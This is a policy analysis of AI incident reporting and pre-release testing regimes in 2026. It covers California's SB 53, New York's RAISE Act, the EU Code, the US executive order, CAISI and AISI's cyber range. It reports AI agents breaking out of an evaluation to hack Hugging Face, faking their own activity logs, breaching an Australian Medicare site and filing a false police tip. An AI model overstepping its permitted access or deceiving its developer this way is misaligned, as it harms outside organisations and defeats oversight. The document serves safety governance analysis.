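Hugging Face, the victim, therefore reported the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system but did not name the system's owner. The company had also gone to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

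On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about different agents, which were attacking OpenAI's own systems. While investigating these, staff found login details that Hugging Face had already replaced after the break-in, and the two companies concluded that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public quickly, the next day, but it had been much slower to understand what its agents were doing. It concedes in its report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

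Two longer accounts followed on 26 August: a 37-page report from OpenAI and a 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the two groups had agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded. Mission Local gives the period they examined as 26 June to 13 July, whereas Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives 7 to 13 July. Neither period includes May, when OpenAI first noticed something odd.

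### What the three schemes count as an incident

Duties to report incidents don't depend on a release date, so they could in principle cover a case like this. The table compares the EU Code with the two state laws.

| | EU Code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death; serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious cybersecurity breach | Four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require actual harm | The same definition as California's |
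| Deadline | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Recipient | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
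| Public? | No | No, apart from anonymous yearly totals | Developers need not publish |

The Code's reporting deadlines run from when a company learns that its model was involved in an incident, while California's run from when the incident is discovered. Counsel Stack, a legal database, publishes the text of California's rules, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives New York's deadline. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* explains that New York's duty to report incidents, like California's, covers both large and smaller frontier developers.

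California's four kinds of critical safety incident are:

1. theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights, if someone dies or is injured as a result;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
3. loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury;
4. a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

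Under the first item, if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the most capable model in California, the developer would not have to report it until someone was hurt.

Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so only the fourth item could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined its conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, soon after OpenAI's announcement. They thought it unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had just used every available means to finish their task. The exception for tests probably did not apply, since the evaluation was designed to measure hacking skills on set tasks, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The last condition was the hardest to meet because the damage was far below what the Act counts as a catastrophe.

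California's officials agreed that the case fell outside the law, and Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The evidence of deception has since become stronger. According to Mission Local, the analysis published on 26 August found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This would help meet the first condition but not the last.

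One argument for a high threshold is that an agency that received a notice for each misbehaving test agent might overlook the serious cases. The office also told Mission Local that the Act was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Arnold and Llerena reply that Californian reports are so short that a wider duty would add little to companies' work. They also object that a developer must decide whether a model was deceptive and whether catastrophic risk has increased before it knows if it must report, although officials need the report to help answer those questions.

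They would instead have companies report anything unexpected that reveals a dangerous ability or a security failure, even if nobody was harmed. A company still dealing with an emergency could send a brief notice and add details later. OpenAI now wants a stronger law too, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

A wider definition would not have been enough without a short deadline. By 5 July, agents had taken over an internal service at OpenAI but had not yet broken into Hugging Face's production systems. If OpenAI had been required to report what it found that day, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 8 July and the Code's five-day deadline on 10 July, both before the break-in began. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended. Only the two shorter deadlines would have given officials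 a chance to grasp the report's significance in time, and they might still have missed it, as OpenAI's own staff did.

Californian reports also contain little detail. A developer gives the date of the incident, why it thinks the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. New York asks for the same four things, according to Morrison Foerster. Neither state's list includes the date on which the developer discovered the incident, so an official reading the form could not tell whether a company took two months to notice a problem or noticed it at once and didn't report it.

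### Confidential summaries of risk from internal use

SB 53 also requires a large developer to send the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, whether or not there has been a release or an accident. *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the Cal OES page through which companies file, quotes the timetable as every three months, or another "reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and communicates to the office in writing.

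In principle, the state would learn about a powerful model through these reports before the public did. A developer that built an unusually capable research prototype in April could have told officials by July that the model might evade its controls and how the company planned to contain it.

The word "any" weakens the duty, because the developer summarises only the assessments it has made, and the Act sets no minimum standard for them. Its published framework must explain how it manages risks from internal use, so a company that assessed nothing would have trouble keeping to its own framework, but it could make the assessments brief. Arnold and Llerena warn that where reporting depends on an assessment with no required contents, companies have a reason to do the assessment less rigorously or skip it. The definition of catastrophic risk also limits what the summaries cover. A company could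 leave out a finding that its agents might well break into another firm's servers if it judged that the damage would be less than a billion dollars.

Outsiders learn almost nothing from these summaries, because the office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know and they are exempt from California's public records law. The office may pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports on to the governor, the Legislature or the federal government, but the clause that allows this does not mention the internal-use summaries. Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing, because national security officials would want to see surprising results from unreleased models, and a state emergency office can do little with them on its own.

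From 1 January 2027, the office must also send the Legislature a yearly report, listed in State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, with anonymous, combined information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The report does not have to cover internal-use summaries. It may also omit the best-known AI incident of 2026, the Hugging Face case, because officials decided that it was not reportable.

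For now the public depends on other channels, such as lawsuits and companies' own reports. The figure of more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing came out in the California Attorney General's lawsuit. The summaries are secret, so nobody outside the office and the company can check whether they mentioned those cases. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months under its Responsible Scaling Policy, but it can change that policy.

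### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after searching back through billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare payments, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The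 prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials did not hear of it until nine days after the email arrived.

The delay totalled 92 days. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI noticed the breach, at least 29 more passed before it told the agency, and the last nine passed within the Australian government. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). His criticism applies best to the 29 days. Searching billions of runs takes time, but by 12 August OpenAI had found the incident and knew whose website it was.

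SB 53 probably did not apply, because the breach injured nobody and there is no sign that the agent deceived OpenAI. New York's law was not yet in force. The EU Code is the most likely of the three to apply, since OpenAI has signed it and it covers serious cybersecurity breaches. But lawyers dispute whether the EU's rules cover incidents in research, the affected website was in Australia, and OpenAI could argue that the breach was not serious. If the Code did apply, a report would have been due by 17 August, five days after 12 August.

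Even a report filed on time would have gone to Brussels. None of the three schemes imposes a general duty on developers to notify an organisation harmed by their model, or that organisation's government. Arnold and Llerena point out that the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with non-EU countries if it has an agreement with them, but this adds a step that officials may not take. Australia plans its own AI safety law for 2027. In such a case, a duty to notify the victim directly would be more useful than a duty to report to another regulator, provided the victim has a contact who reads the message the same day.

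### The false police tip

On 18 July, a month after the Medicare breach, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website for tips about unsolved murders. Anthropic had asked the model to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The form indicated that the sender might have information about a real killing. The website's records show that the tip was marked as spam, and it never reached the police, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

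Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip* (2026). *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a report that the company took over two months to discover the incident. If so, Anthropic discovered it no earlier than about 18 September and told the police at most 19 days later.

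| Case | From the event to its discovery by the developer | From discovery to telling those affected |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days from the start of the break-in | Same day |
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days |
| Police tip | More than two months | At most 19 days |

Anthropic does not seem to have been required to report the tip. It caused no injury or serious damage, and the model did not try to deceive Anthropic. If Haiku, a small model, falls below California's threshold for a frontier model, the Act only encourages developers to report incidents involving it. Anthropic still disclosed the tip two days after the call, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), as one of several cases in which Claude acted on real websites without permission. The company briefed the White House on the cases that involved US government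 agencies and notified each agency.

The tip itself did little harm, and a law requiring a formal report on every form that an AI agent wrongly fills in would be hard to defend. The slow discovery is more worrying, because a convincing false tip could have misled detectives for two months before the model's developer knew.

A reporting deadline would have made little difference here. Even a strict limit of 15 days from discovery would have brought the call forward by four days at most. In the Medicare case, the same limit would have saved at least two weeks, and the Code's five-day limit more than three weeks. But a deadline that starts at discovery gives a company no reason to discover incidents sooner, and may even reward it for not looking, since the deadline then never takes effect. To shorten the time to discovery, shown in the first column, a law would have to require monitoring of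 internal models. SB 53 comes closest by making large developers describe how they identify critical safety incidents, but each company sets its own standard and only the gravest incidents count.

### AISI's call for better practice during development

Britain's AI Security Institute reached a similar diagnosis in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026. The institute warns that progress in AI has outpaced several of the practices that companies use to manage risk, especially because risks are "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". This is a notable change of emphasis for an institute that Britain founded to assess new models around the time of their release.

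AISI wants new technical practices and controls that apply while companies are still building and testing a model. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes AISI's paper as guidance on gaps that appear during training and evaluation. AISI intends to develop the practices with companies and other technical bodies, such as its American counterpart CAISI, and hopes they will later inform formal standards. AISI says it is not trying to impose requirements.

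OpenAI's plans after the break-in suggest what such practices could look like at one company. It promised several independent layers of security around its research systems, so that one flaw would no longer be enough for an escape, and automated attacks on those systems to find weaknesses first. It would also monitor its models' written reasoning and put incident response under central control. OpenAI tested its automatic reviewer, a program that already checks agents' actions in its products, on records from the July incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI had not been using the reviewer in the tests where its models were least restrained.

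Central control of incidents matters because somebody has to recognise that an agent escaping its test is a reason to halt the test. Better monitoring would have produced more alarms, but on 27 June the on-call staff correctly traced the alarm to agents in a cyber evaluation and still advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later, the leaders responsible for incidents still did not appreciate how much the agents were communicating with one another.

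Companies can adopt these practices without a law, and the summer's publicity has given them strong reasons to. They can also drop any that slow research, as OpenAI acknowledged its emergency restrictions did. Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants firmer rules. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published five weeks after AISI's paper, lists mandatory incident reporting and controls on training and internal deployment among the gaps in British regulation.

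## Government testing before release in the United States

Officials who read a Model Report or an incident report depend on the developer's description of its own model. In the United States, federal officials also test some models themselves before release. An executive order of 2 June 2026 added a second kind of review, for the models most capable of cyberattacks. Both are officially voluntary for developers.

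### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, began as the US AI Safety Institute within the standards agency NIST. In August 2024, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on access to their major new models. The agreements also provide for joint research on evaluation, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

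The Trump administration renegotiated both agreements to reflect its own priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. CAISI promised evaluations before deployment and "targeted research" on what frontier models can do and how to secure them, according to the announcement in OrangeSlices AI's *DOC NIST's CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements concern national security, which is broader than cyberattacks, so they leave room to test for other dangers.

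CAISI cannot require developers to share their models. Its agreements with them are voluntary, and it is also the industry's main point of contact in the government, according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's newest name. A developer that disliked CAISI's findings could decline to share its next model, which gives the centre some reason to avoid antagonizing developers.

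### From Mythos to the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find complicated software flaws and work out how to exploit them. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Anthropic said it had already found thousands of such flaws. Officials then argued over how much the government should intervene. In a commentary that Lawfare first published, Bullock notes that the administration considered compulsory review modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a new drug before a company can sell it.

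It settled on something much weaker. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had invited leading AI executives to a signing in late May but abruptly postponed it. President Trump signed a nearly identical text on 2 June. The lobbying firm BGR compared the two versions in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and found two notable differences. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while the signed order allows up to 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14. The signed order also added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials the lead agencies must consult.

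### The order step by step

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to design the review. The table shows how a model moves through the review.

| Step | What the order provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Agencies build a classified process for measuring cyber capabilities and set a threshold | The tests and the threshold |
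| Finding | A developer can ask whether a model still in development is a "covered frontier model"; the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides | How long a decision takes; whether the developer can appeal |
| Access | The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners" | Which version of the model; what officials do with it |
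| Trusted partners | The developer and the government choose the organisations that get the model early | Who qualifies; what happens if the two disagree |
| Release | No licence or permit | What happens if officials find a serious danger |

The Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA, which helps protect civilian computer systems) lead the design. They consult the White House and, through NIST, the Commerce Department. For the finding on a particular model, the NSA's director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science and technology adviser and the head of CISA. NIST has no named role in that decision. The order does not mention CAISI, although CAISI already had testing agreements with five developers.

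The order also directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, which helps explain the Treasury's role. It directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Early access is therefore meant to let officials find out how dangerous a model is and to let defenders use it to repair their systems before attackers get anything similar.

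Under the sentence on licensing, nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so officials cannot cite the section as grounds for a veto. But the sentence applies only to that section, and the order elsewhere preserves any powers agencies have under other laws. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so if officials kept using a model after 30 days or leaked details of it, the developer would have to rely on a contract or another law.

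### When the 30 days end

The 30 days run before release to other trusted partners, as the law firm A&O Shearman explains in *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. Much of the press, including The American Bazaar, mistakenly described the period as running before public release. NTD's *Trump Signs AI 'Cyber Defense' Executive Order* (2026), for example, describes a review "30 days before a full public release".

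If a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and software companies on 1 April and to the public on 1 June, the government's access could begin on 2 March under the order. Under the mistaken reading, it would begin on 2 May, a month after the banks and software companies got the model.

If officials' early access were tied to public release, it might never begin for some models. According to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with 50 organisations so that they could find and patch flaws, but did not open it to the public. Under such a rule, officials would have had no early access to the model that prompted the order.

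Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could give officials two days and still be within the framework as the order describes it. The order does not require the developer to wait for the tests to finish or to respond to the results.

### What the developer hands over

The order provides for access to the model but does not mention test results, a risk assessment or a safety plan. The EU, by contrast, normally relies on documents, and its officials test the model only in exceptional cases. American officials could find problems the developer never thought to test for, but without the developer's results they may spend much of their month repeating its work.

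"Access" could mean that officials send questions to a model on the developer's servers, or that the developer delivers the weights for use on a classified network. Officials might get the version that customers will use, or one without safeguards. The version tested can determine the result, as it did in SecureBio's DNA-synthesis test of GPT-6.2 Astra. An NSA tester who wanted to know what a thief could do with stolen weights would need the version without safeguards.

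The order attaches conditions to protect the developer, covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property, limits on use, and insider misuse of the access. The condition on insider misuse matters because an employee who copied a covered model would have a powerful hacking tool.

Officials presumably also need some access to a model before the 30 days start, because they have to run the benchmark to find out whether it is covered. The order says only that developers can "engage" the government at that stage.

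### The framework completed in August

The agencies' deadline was 1 August. On 3 August, a White House official said the framework was complete, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Staff went through it with the industry on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three people familiar with the discussions, who said that the White House did not plan to publish the framework and that only participating companies would get the details. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies that met officials, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The White House announced no agreements afterwards.

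The public therefore still has only the order to rely on, and the framework's answers to the questions in the table's right-hand column are secret.

Classification explains part of this. A published benchmark would show foreign governments which kinds of attack worry the NSA, and a developer could train a model to score just below a published threshold. But the order classifies only the benchmarking process. It does not require secrecy about the starting date, the rules protecting developers' property or the way officials choose trusted partners, and publishing those details would not help an attacker much.

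Critics immediately objected to the secrecy. Forlini (2026) quotes one reaction in its title, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Axios noted that researchers, policymakers and American allies would have to guess how the administration planned to carry out one of its main AI policies. By early September the dispute had reached the courts. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reports a suit against federal agencies and criticism of the framework by the advocacy group Protect Democracy. Hale also reports allegations that the secrecy could hide manipulation of AI and corruption, which are hard to test while the framework remains secret.

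The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. There is no public record of its use on a named model. The lack of a record is weak evidence that nobody has used it, because the NSA shares its assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", and the agency and the company could keep private a finding that a model is covered.

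### CAISI after the order

CAISI had been the more open of the government's testers. Administration officials then told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Gizmodo describes a fight inside the White House over who gets to review powerful models and how much of that work the public sees.

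In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISI. By November the White House had asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its offices, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

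CAISI still publishes some work. NIST lists draft guidance on measuring "uplift" (how much a model helps people do something), practices for responding to incidents during training and evaluation, and an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August. But outsiders do not get regular government findings on the American models they are about to use. SecureBio's public report on GPT-6.2 Astra let readers check OpenAI's account. If CAISI finds a similar fault and tells only the developer, the developer can still fix it, but nobody else learns that the first version failed.

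Closer White House control could make the work faster and better coordinated, since the order spreads responsibility across many agencies. It also puts testers under people who promote the American AI industry and negotiate with its companies. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a test result for political reasons. An independent centre that published regularly would make such changes easier to rule out.

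### How voluntary the review is

Days before the framework was complete, Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, still listed whether it was truly voluntary as an open question. The framework is legally voluntary because a developer can decline, and the order contains no penalty for doing so.

In practice officials have other ways to press a company. In the spring, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend Mythos Preview to another 70 organisations, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. It cited national security and asked whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both existing users and the government. Officials raised these objections before the June order existed, partly because the government was a customer worried about its own supply. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on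 AI*, notes that Lawfare titled its analysis of the order's background "AI Governance by Phone Call".

Government purchasing is another source of pressure. In May the administration was considering a plan to require the Pentagon to test AI models deployed to federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). A company could have refused testing and sold only to private customers, but few large developers would want to give up the public sector. The June order contains no such condition. The plan is evidence that officials were willing to consider one, but not that they have used contracts to enforce the framework.

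Secrecy also puts some pressure on developers to participate. Only participants see the details, so a developer that stays out cannot easily tell whether its next model would count as covered or what the government would expect of it. Company lawyers seem to be planning for developers to participate. The law firm Skadden advised developers to consider whether their release timetables should allow for the 30 days, and warned in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) that the voluntary framework could become the basis for more substantial federal oversight.

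The scheme still falls short of licensing, because a developer can release a model on the planned date with the tests unfinished, whereas a licensing authority can keep a model off the market indefinitely. Outsiders do not know what the consequences of refusing would be, because no developer is publicly known to have refused. They could be serious for a company with large government contracts and may be minimal for one without them.

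### The case for a narrow, secret review

The best argument for starting with cyberattacks is that early access can directly reduce the danger. If a model finds a flaw in a widely used operating system, the manufacturer can patch it before criminals can use that model or a rival with similar abilities. Giving the government a month of early access, and trusted partners a further period, is useful even if the tests reveal nothing surprising.

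Cyber capabilities are also easier to measure than most, because a computer can check whether a model got into a test system. Anthropic's biology trial of Mythos 5.2, by contrast, needed people to grade written reports for feasibility, and a proper test of whether a plan works would need a laboratory. The NSA knows of attack methods that no developer has seen, and it could not include them in a public test without revealing them.

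A narrow review is also more likely to fit into a month. To examine every model for every danger, the NSA would need more time, which the industry resisted, or far more staff.

The director of the NSA helps set the threshold and then decides which models exceed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards, while agencies still make the final decision. These centres have secure buildings and cleared staff and take no money from the developers. Their involvement would take time, which is scarce in a 30-day review. The paper also recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. A bank with early access can repair its systems before a bank without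 it, and no public rule currently explains why one is chosen over the other.

The NSA also has an interest in using these models. Part of its work is breaking into foreign computer systems, so a model that finds unknown flaws is useful to it as well as dangerous. The proposal would only partly address this interest. The order calls for "appropriate" limits on use, but the public cannot see them.

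### Biology and loss of control

A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify as a covered frontier model, no matter how dangerous it was. The June order has no equivalent of the Biden order's separate threshold for biological models.

GPT-6.2 Astra shows a different gap, since officials could have tested it and still missed the fault that SecureBio found. OpenAI rated the model Critical for cybersecurity, so it is the sort of model the order is meant to cover, and officials might well have had access to it before release. But the fault concerned requests about DNA synthesis, and a tester running a cyber benchmark would have had no reason to look for it. It is also odd that the Department of Energy is not among the lead agencies, since Biden had told it to prepare for such work, though the order allows coordination with other agencies.

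Loss of control fits the order slightly better, because a model needs hacking skills to escape a well-guarded test environment. A benchmark of those skills would identify the models most able to escape, but it would not measure how often they try. That depends heavily on the instructions and software around a model, as OpenAI found after the Hugging Face break-in, so two models with the same score could behave very differently.

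The order's timing also does not suit such cases. The 30-day period runs back from a planned release, and the research prototype in the Hugging Face case never had one. Developers can ask for a finding on a model still in development, but they are not required to.

AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* complains that, judging from leaks, the framework seems to miss many of the core concerns about AI safety. Leaks are a poor basis for judging a secret document, and the framework may cover more than the order requires. Defenders can also answer that CAISI's agreements are not limited to cyberattacks, so the NSA could specialise in those while CAISI looks at the rest. That division of labour would make sense with a well-staffed CAISI, but it is less convincing when the centre has no permanent leader.

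The argument from patching can also be used to argue that the case for government testing is stronger for biology than for cyberattacks, even though the biology tests are slower and harder to score. A software company can repair a flaw within weeks, even after a model is out. There is no comparable repair once someone has learned how to make a dangerous virus, so it matters more to find out before release whether a model can help with that.

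### The bill that one senator stopped

On 29 September 2026 Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*), which would make government access compulsory. He sought unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects, and the Republican Ted Cruz objected. The table compares the bill's terms, from Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), with the June order.

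| | June order | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Voluntary | Compulsory for frontier developers |
| Lead body | The NSA, for findings | A new AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department |
| Access | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | At least 45 days before release |
| Standards | A classified cyber benchmark | Enforceable technical standards and security controls |
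| Safety plans | None | Required |
| Incident reports | None | Within 30 days, or 72 hours for an imminent threat to national security |

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so the 45 days would have begun on 3 October, more than three weeks before SecureBio got access. But the board might have had to test an unfinished model, because OpenAI was still sending SecureBio updated versions on 6 November. According to Roll Call, the bill would require access but not the board's consent to a release. Enforceable standards could have much the same effect as a consent requirement if a model failed to meet them.

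Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor, asked whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price. Cruz replied that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and warned against legislating hastily while the United States was racing China. His objection to the board's authority has some merit, because a board that both writes and enforces standards would have a role similar to the NSA's under the order, though the board's rules would be published.

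Opposition only partly followed party lines. Josh Hawley, a Republican, called for mandatory testing before deployment in a newspaper article the same day. In 2025 Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had proposed a compulsory programme in the Department of Energy for developers above a computation threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Warner had introduced an earlier bill in July, the Secure AI Development Act, which combined compulsory tests with voluntary incident reports, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026).

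Because a single objection was enough, the episode shows little about how the Senate would have voted. Cruz said he was still working on a bill about catastrophic risk with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. But Everett and Gold (2026) had reported that morning, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that talks between the parties were stuck. Warner promised to keep pushing after the November elections. In the House, Speaker Mike Johnson would not commit to any legislation and pointed instead to the voluntary accord that AI executives signed at the White House that day.

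## Testing by agreement in Britain and approval by filing in China

Like CAISI, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the models that developers agree to share. But AISI still publishes detailed results on named American models, which CAISI has largely stopped doing. China goes further than either country by requiring approval, but its tests mostly concern the content of a chatbot's answers rather than whether the model could break into a company's network.

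### How AISI gets a model

AISI is a research organisation within a government department, and no law entitles it to see a model. It evaluates models before and after release in voluntary collaboration with their developers, and had tested more than 30 by October 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2025). The minister had been asked to assess how compulsory testing would affect public risk, but the answer described the voluntary system without giving that assessment.

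The AI Security Institute (AISI) can test an open-weight model without the developer's agreement, because anyone can download and run it. But it can do so only once the weights are public, when nobody can recall them. AISI has also found that the most capable models are consistently closed. Outsiders can reach these models only through the developer, so AISI depends on the company to test them.

The tests run by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) cover chemistry and biology as well as cyberattacks, so they are broader than the benchmark in the American order of June 2026. AISI wants to see a model's full ability in cyber tests, so it was standard practice to run them with the developer's cyber classifiers switched off. CyberScoop reported this after models behaved in unexpected ways during AISI's testing.

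A developer that learns of a fault from AISI can release the model anyway or fix the fault first, as OpenAI did after SecureBio's warning about GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI publishes results for some models. Earlier in 2026, for example, it published cyber evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

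AISI does not certify models as safe. Its stated mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks. Certification would require a standard that a model could pass or fail, and Britain has not set one. Tests can also understate a model's ability, so a certificate based on failed attacks could mislead people. A developer that expected to be refused a certificate could stop sharing its models.

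### The Astra network test

In November 2026, AISI tested OpenAI's newest models on a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model has to attack without human help. The range, called Zero Energy, represents the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

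In earlier ranges, AISI had left a weak route for models to find. The builders of Zero Energy instead followed standard defensive practice, so a model had to discover a weakness that they had missed. This makes success more impressive, but failure is harder to interpret because AISI could not be certain in advance that there was any way in.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
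| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. The "five hours" in many headlines was the length of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would succeed in 12 runs out of 12 about one time in 20, so the model's 12 successes do not prove that it always succeeds. Even a 78% success rate would be alarming at $168 per run.

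Besides applying known techniques, both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

Several conditions limit what follows from the result. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) goes through them in detail:

- AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards.
- The network had automated defences but no security team watching for intruders and responding.
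- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended, though no login details.
- The models had no internet access.
- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users.

The setup error matters most for the claim that the models "broke in". They began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining initial access, so the test shows that they could take over a hardened network from inside, but not that they could have gained that access themselves. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately. The lack of internet access, however, probably made the task harder. AISI regards the result as a minimum estimate of the models' abilities.

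With safeguards on, an ordinary user should get much less help. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Zero Energy test could neither confirm nor contradict OpenAI's figure because it was run with safeguards off.

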